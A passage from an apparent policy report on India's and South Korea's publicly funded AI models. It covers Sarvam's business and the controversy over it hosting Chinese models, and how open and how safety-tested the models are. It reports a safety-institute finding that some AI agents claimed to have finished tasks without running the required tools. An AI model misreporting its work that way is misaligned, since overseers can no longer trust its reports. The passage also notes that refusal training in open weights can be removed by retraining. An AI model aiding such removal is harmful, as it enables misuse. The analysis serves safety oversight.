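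Sarvam's systems power voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity program, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* The company said in July that it handled more than two million conversations a day. Its revenue rose from ₹1.5 crore to ₹45.1 crore (about $5 million) in the 2026 financial year. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India by May 2026, so Sarvam still accounts for a small part of the country's AI use.

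### The trillion-parameter plan

In late July 2026, at its first developer conference, Sarvam announced a model of more than a trillion parameters. According to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, Kumar said the company was training it from scratch in India for coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and expected it within six months, which would be by about the end of January 2027. In mid-November the company still planned to launch it "soon", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

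Sarvam missed its last six-month deadline, which was for a model about a tenth the size of the one it now plans, though the new plan is not late yet. The company has more money now, and Dhruvaraj reports that it can use about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. A larger model is not guaranteed to be good, as South Korea's second round showed.

### What the other teams have released

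Two other teams launched models at the February summit. BharatGen launched Param2, a mixture-of-experts language model with 17 billion parameters that covers 22 Indian languages. IMPRI puts BharatGen's support at ₹900 crore to ₹988.6 crore, the most of any team, and describes Param2 as a step toward a trillion-parameter "mother model". So far, Param2 is a modest return on such a large grant. IMPRI counts it as a sovereign model but does not say whether BharatGen trained it from scratch.

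Gnani AI showed Vachana, a text-to-speech model for customer support and government services. According to *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026), it can copy a person's voice from less than ten seconds of audio and use it in up to 12 Indian languages. Gnani keeps its models and data in India. The ministry had announced a 14-billion-parameter model for real-time speech, but it is unclear whether Vachana is that model or part of it.

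In the most recent launch, on 26 November 2026, the ministry presented Chariot-1, from Chariot Artificial Intelligence. It consists of a language model and a text-to-speech model for English and ten Indian languages, both trained from scratch in India, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The ministry's statement, as IANS reports it, does not give a parameter count.

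Chariot's more interesting contribution may be IndicShift, a shared alphabet for Indian scripts. Many of these scripts have letters for the same sounds but write them differently, so a model normally has to learn each script separately. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 letters. Chariot reports that it needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's method and improves results in Indian languages by 5 to 8 percent with the same amount of computing. Fewer tokens also make a model cheaper to run. The team has made IndicShift open source, so the other Indian developers could test and adopt it.

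The ministry describes Chariot as one of the first four teams it selected. None of the four had that name when the ministry announced them in 2025, so Chariot is presumably a new name for Soket AI or Gan AI. If it is Soket, the company may have produced some version of the 120-billion-parameter model it promised.

Only three of the 12 selected organisations had launched a model by February 2026. Soket, Gan AI, Tech Mahindra and the analytics company Fractal were among those that had not. That count is ten months old and predates Chariot-1, so others may have launched models since.

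### The government's stake in Sarvam

Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares, in exchange for computing. In June 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing The Economic Times, reported that the government expected to get 1 to 2 percent of the company. The debt was to convert during a funding round of about $300 million that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion.

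At that valuation the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, which on paper is more than the subsidy of about $11 million, though the government could not easily sell shares in a private company. Free Press Journal reports that the mission covers up to 40 percent of GPU costs, which supports treating the smaller of the two published figures for Sarvam's support as the subsidy.

It is unclear whether the conversion took place. The round had reached about $309 million by August, after Nvidia invested $75 million, so the point at which it was expected has probably passed. A government shareholding is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

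### Chinese models on an Indian service

On 17 November 2026, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan told a conference in Bengaluru that India could become a "digital colony" by exporting its data and importing intelligence. The same day, Sarvam announced Token Factory in a blog post. The service lets businesses run models on GPUs in India and pay by the token. Six of its eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own, according to *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026). The list includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, as well as Google's Gemma (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026).

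Critics objected to Sarvam offering Chinese models because the government had supported it to build Indian ones. Bordoloi mostly defends the company but writes that public money is in effect subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. The founders deny this. In Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), Raghavan said that private money had paid for all the chips behind the service. Kumar said that selling tokens brings in money to build models.

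On 25 November the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said the government had found no misuse of its support, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports the government's position that it funded the development of Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services are separate. The ministry is not a neutral judge, since it chose Sarvam and may now own part of it. But nobody has produced evidence that subsidised chips run the service. Critics could argue that the subsidy freed Sarvam's own money for Token Factory, though that argument would apply equally to anything else the company did.

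Raghavan also argued that the service itself reduces dependence because customers' data stays in India. He is partly right, since a Chinese company cannot read what users type into a copy of its model on Sarvam's servers and would struggle to take that copy away. But Raghavan had complained that India exports data and imports intelligence, and the service would stop only the data exports. India would still import the intelligence and rely on Chinese labs to publish better models. Those models may also carry political slants, as Sarvam found when it was generating training answers in 2025.

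Demand for its own models may be the harder problem for Sarvam. The company already handles more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, so businesses evidently want cheap, capable models and do not much mind where they come from. Token Factory gives Sarvam ready customers for its trillion-parameter model if that model is good, but if it is mediocre, the company will have a commercial reason to keep selling Chinese models and spend less on its own.

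Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, think the government has backed a few chosen companies without creating the conditions for an industry, and they consider this a larger failure than anything in the argument about Sarvam. An industry would also need firms that make chips, applications and security products. They cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 computing grants up to 8 October. Builders of foundation models received about 83 percent of the ₹12.75 billion in subsidies, and government bodies another 12.5 percent. Researchers and students received 0.8 percent, and some got as little as ₹18.

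Training a large model takes far more computing than most research projects, so the 83 percent is less damning than it sounds. The number of researchers and small companies that asked for GPUs and were turned away would be better evidence. Their point about security is stronger. They report that underground markets charge around $1,000 per terabyte for prompts and answers taken from companies that host AI models, and that India has no mature security standard for such companies. Data kept in India can still leak if the company hosting the model is careless.

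## How openly are the models released, and who checks their safety?

The South Korean teams and Sarvam have published the weights of their main models, but far less is public about how safe the models are. Most of the published safety results come from the developers, and neither country requires models of this size to pass a safety test before release.

### What the teams publish

South Korea's ministry rewarded plans for open models when it chose the first five teams, and LG's licences have become more permissive. An older licence, LG AI Research's *EXAONE AI Model 1.2 NC*, allowed people to modify a model only for research and education, and required the names of modified versions to begin with "EXAONE". LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use, modification and resale. On the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*,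 LG also tells users not to use it maliciously. Apache 2.0 contains no such condition, so LG would probably struggle to enforce this.

Early reports disagreed about whether Sarvam would publish its model. MeitY had described the planned model as open source, and Sarvam did release the weights. "Open-weight" is the more accurate term, though, because outsiders do not have the data they would need to retrain the models.

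The same is true of the South Korean models, although their developers describe the training in some detail. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on the company's round-one model, gives the number of GPUs, the learning rates and the mix of data at each stage. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that more than 80 percent of the main training data was English and that about 60 percent was synthetic. It omits the data mix for the first two stages of later training, in which the model learned to follow instructions and reason.

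Few people can run the largest models themselves. LG's instructions for K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters, call for two servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs each. The model's page showed 3,334 downloads in a month. Most users will therefore depend on a company that hosts the model, though they can choose which one.

Open weights also help researchers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used the first K-EXAONE to imitate survey respondents, notes that a researcher can keep one version of an open-weight model and rerun it indefinitely, while a company can change a hosted model without warning. The researchers nevertheless used K-EXAONE through a hosting service, which reduces this advantage.

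### Does it matter that nobody can recall them?

A company that hosts a model can fix a fault for everyone at once and block a user who asks for help with a crime, but it can do neither for downloaded copies. The safeguards in those copies are also easy to remove. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusals, which adjusts its weights. Anyone who has the weights can undo this by training the model again on examples of compliance, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

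For the models released so far, this probably adds little danger, because people who want to misuse a model have better options. In LG's own comparison, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also open-weight, beat K-EXAONE 2.0 by 80.6 to 68.2 at fixing software and by 64.0 to 43.8 at command-line work. It also did far worse on one of LG's two safety tests. Someone planning a cyberattack would therefore get more capable and more compliant help from DeepSeek's model.

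Local languages are a possible exception, since fraud in Korea requires fluent Korean more than advanced science. But the extra help would be small, because Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 on Upstage's set of Korean tests and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 84.9. Publishing the weights of a speech system like Gnani's Vachana could add more risk than publishing a language model well below the frontier, because good voice cloning in Indian languages probably has fewer substitutes.

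South Korea's planned Frontier AI project could change the answer. If its models only match the best Chinese open models, misusers will still have an equally good alternative. But one of the government's stated aims is to overtake those models. If it succeeds, a South Korean release would be the most capable model anyone could download. The argument that misusers have better alternatives would then no longer hold, and testing the model after publication would be too late.

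The government could withhold such a model from public release and still achieve its main goal of secure access, because South Korean organisations could have the weights without their being published. Smaller companies and foreign researchers would lose the most. A reasonable compromise would be to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, and delay publication only if the model is well ahead of those people can already download.

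### What the government tested

In round two of the contest, safety was one of seven areas in the NIA's 15-point benchmark, according to 서. If the areas counted equally, which the ministry has not confirmed, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100. The difference between a perfect safety score and a zero would then be smaller than the 3.2 points by which Motif trailed LG.

The ministry published the NIA totals without separate safety scores, saying it had weighed transparency against the effect on the companies. It also checked that each model met a minimum standard of originality, but described no such standard for safety. Under the published rules, a team could lose its place for borrowing an encoder, while a poor safety score would lower its total by a couple of points.

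South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korean AISI), which opened in November 2024, tests models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the behaviour of autonomous agents, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026). It tested 42 South Korean and foreign models from January 2025 to April 2026, but the list it published in May 2026 gave little more than their names and the test categories. The main exception was Kakao's Kanana, which the institute had assessed with a telecoms standards body, as ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) reports. People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to reveal how far the contest's models trailed those of the big American companies.

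In June the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from future tests unless the company refused, but said some models might stay anonymous. The institute had just released its first detailed report, a joint study with its Singaporean counterpart of whether AI agents leak data during ordinary tasks. Agents that did their tasks well often still mishandled sensitive information, and some reported finishing work when they had not run the tools it required. The report labels the models A, B and C, so a buyer cannot use it to choose between them.

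Companies with bad results have the most reason to refuse, which weakens the promise. In a November interview with ZDNet Korea, Kim Myung-joo listed the safety evaluation of the contest's models among the institute's achievements but gave no scores. He said his main problem was access, since companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. He has also asked the government for a sealed facility where companies could test models without risk to outside systems.

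Access should be the easier problem for the contest's models. Anyone can test them once the weights are released, and the ministry could give GPUs only to teams that agree to earlier access and to publication of the results.

### What the developers tested

LG has published the most about safety testing. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) lists two safety tests for the first model, WildJailbreak and KGC-Safety. WildJailbreak is a public collection of prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. KGC-Safety is LG's own test and covers universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivity and future risk. For K-EXAONE 2.0, LG reports KGC-Safety and ROK-Fortress, which covers geopolitically sensitive situations.

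| Model | KGC-Safety | ROK-Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The first K-EXAONE scored almost perfectly on KGC-Safety, which LG wrote, but poorly on the other test, where a Chinese model beat it by 25 points. This gap is a good reason to be cautious about LG's own test. An older LG model, EXAONE 4.0, had scored only 58 on KGC-Safety, according to Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*. LG probably made its models safer, but a developer that writes its own test can easily end up training for it. The new model's high score on ROK-Fortress is therefore more informative than its 99.8 on KGC-Safety, although LG ran both.

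"Korean sensitivity" also combines giving dangerous help with taking a foreign view of a disputed Korean issue, and a model can lose points for either. Both may matter to a South Korean ministry, but only the first is a safety problem in the usual sense.

LG also reviews its projects internally. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* reports 219 potential risks found in about 60 projects in 2025. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the risks were.

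SK Telecom's report on A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model larger than the first K-EXAONE, has seven categories of tests, none of them for safety. Its table of later training data has no safety category either, and its limitations section discusses computing and the lack of image input. SK Telecom may have tested safety privately, but the report doesn't show how the model handles harmful requests.

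Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a sensible design for safety training, but its results tables contain no safety benchmark that would show whether the training worked. The report sets out 38 categories of risk. Upstage trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as for help making a bomb, and to explain the dangers. For subjects such as suicide, where a bare refusal could itself do harm, Upstage trained it to respond supportively and point to professional help. The training also included harmless questions that look dangerous, so that the model would not refuse too often.

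For Solar Open 2, Upstage trained twelve specialist models and combined what they had learned into one. One specialist was for safety and another for abstention, or knowing when not to answer. In Upstage's blind test against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation, Solar Open 2 won 44.1 percent of the comparisons and lost 26.6 percent, with some of its widest leads in safety and honesty. This suggests that it is better than one Chinese rival by Korean standards, but does not show how often either model gives dangerous help.

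The most useful outside evidence on Sarvam's models is Artificial Analysis's finding that they tend to guess when they lack the relevant fact. This does not show how they respond to harmful requests, which is harder to assess because results can vary by language. Kim Myung-joo points out that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, and Sarvam's models would need testing in many more than two languages.

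None of these results shows how the models behave after someone has deliberately removed their safeguards. For an open-weight model, the more important test would measure what it can do once it no longer refuses harmful requests.

### Which rules apply

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its main safety duties apply to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, who must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and prepare for accidents.

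No model from the contest comes close to the threshold. LG reports using 1.52 × 10²⁴ calculations to train the first K-EXAONE. SK Telecom planned about 2.55 × 10²⁴ for A.X K1, and the threshold is 39 times that. By the usual rule of thumb, Solar Open took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ and Solar Open 2 about 1.1 × 10²⁴. K-EXAONE 2.0, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, would have needed about 450 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 40 times as many as its predecessor used. Motif's GPUs could probably have supplied less than a tenth of the computing needed to reach it in five months.

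The Frontier AI project could train a model that reaches the 10²⁶-calculation threshold for these duties. SK Telecom assumed in its plan that each H200 would do 3.84 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would reach the threshold in about ten months. The Vera Rubin chips the government wants to buy are several times faster, so a team that got most of them could reach it within a few months.

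Some lighter duties already apply to companies that offer generative AI, which must tell users about it and label what it produces. Sensitive uses such as medical care and hiring carry further requirements. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Because these rules are aimed at businesses, they would do little about a person abroad who downloads a model and alters it to stop refusing harmful requests.

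India has no comparable law. The AI Governance Guidelines that MeitY published in November 2025 are voluntary and rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection and online content. Under the guidelines, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions that the ministry announced in January 2025, has a role in research and testing but cannot block a release.

The Korean AISI also cannot decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do. Kim Myung-joo describes its job as supplying evidence to companies and the government, which make those decisions.

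### One ministry in several roles

South Korea's science ministry pays for the contest's models, sets the scoring and picks the winners. It also enforces the AI Basic Act, and the Korean AI Safety Institute is part of a research institute under the ministry's authority. A poor safety result for a model it had chosen would embarrass the ministry.

The NIA has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It supports the teams' work on training data, as Upstage and SK Telecom acknowledge in their reports, and LG used NIA data to improve K-EXAONE's Korean. The NIA also runs the benchmark that includes the safety questions. Nobody has shown that test questions leaked into the training data, but the NIA should explain how it keeps the two separate.

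In India, MeitY funds the models, wrote the guidelines and oversees the safety institute. It may also own a small stake in Sarvam, which would give it a financial interest in the company's success.

There is a good case for some closeness between testers and developers. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, expensive GPUs and people who understand how the model was built, and a ministry that funds the developer can arrange all of these. An independent regulator with no money to offer might have to wait for the public release. Faults are also easier to fix when testers and developers talk regularly.

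But this reason for testing the models closely does not justify letting the sponsor or the developer decide which results the public sees. The ministry could keep its safety institute and let it publish named results for every publicly funded model, except for details that would help an attacker. It would also be useful for an outside group to repeat some of the tests, which it could do without anyone's permission because the weights are open.
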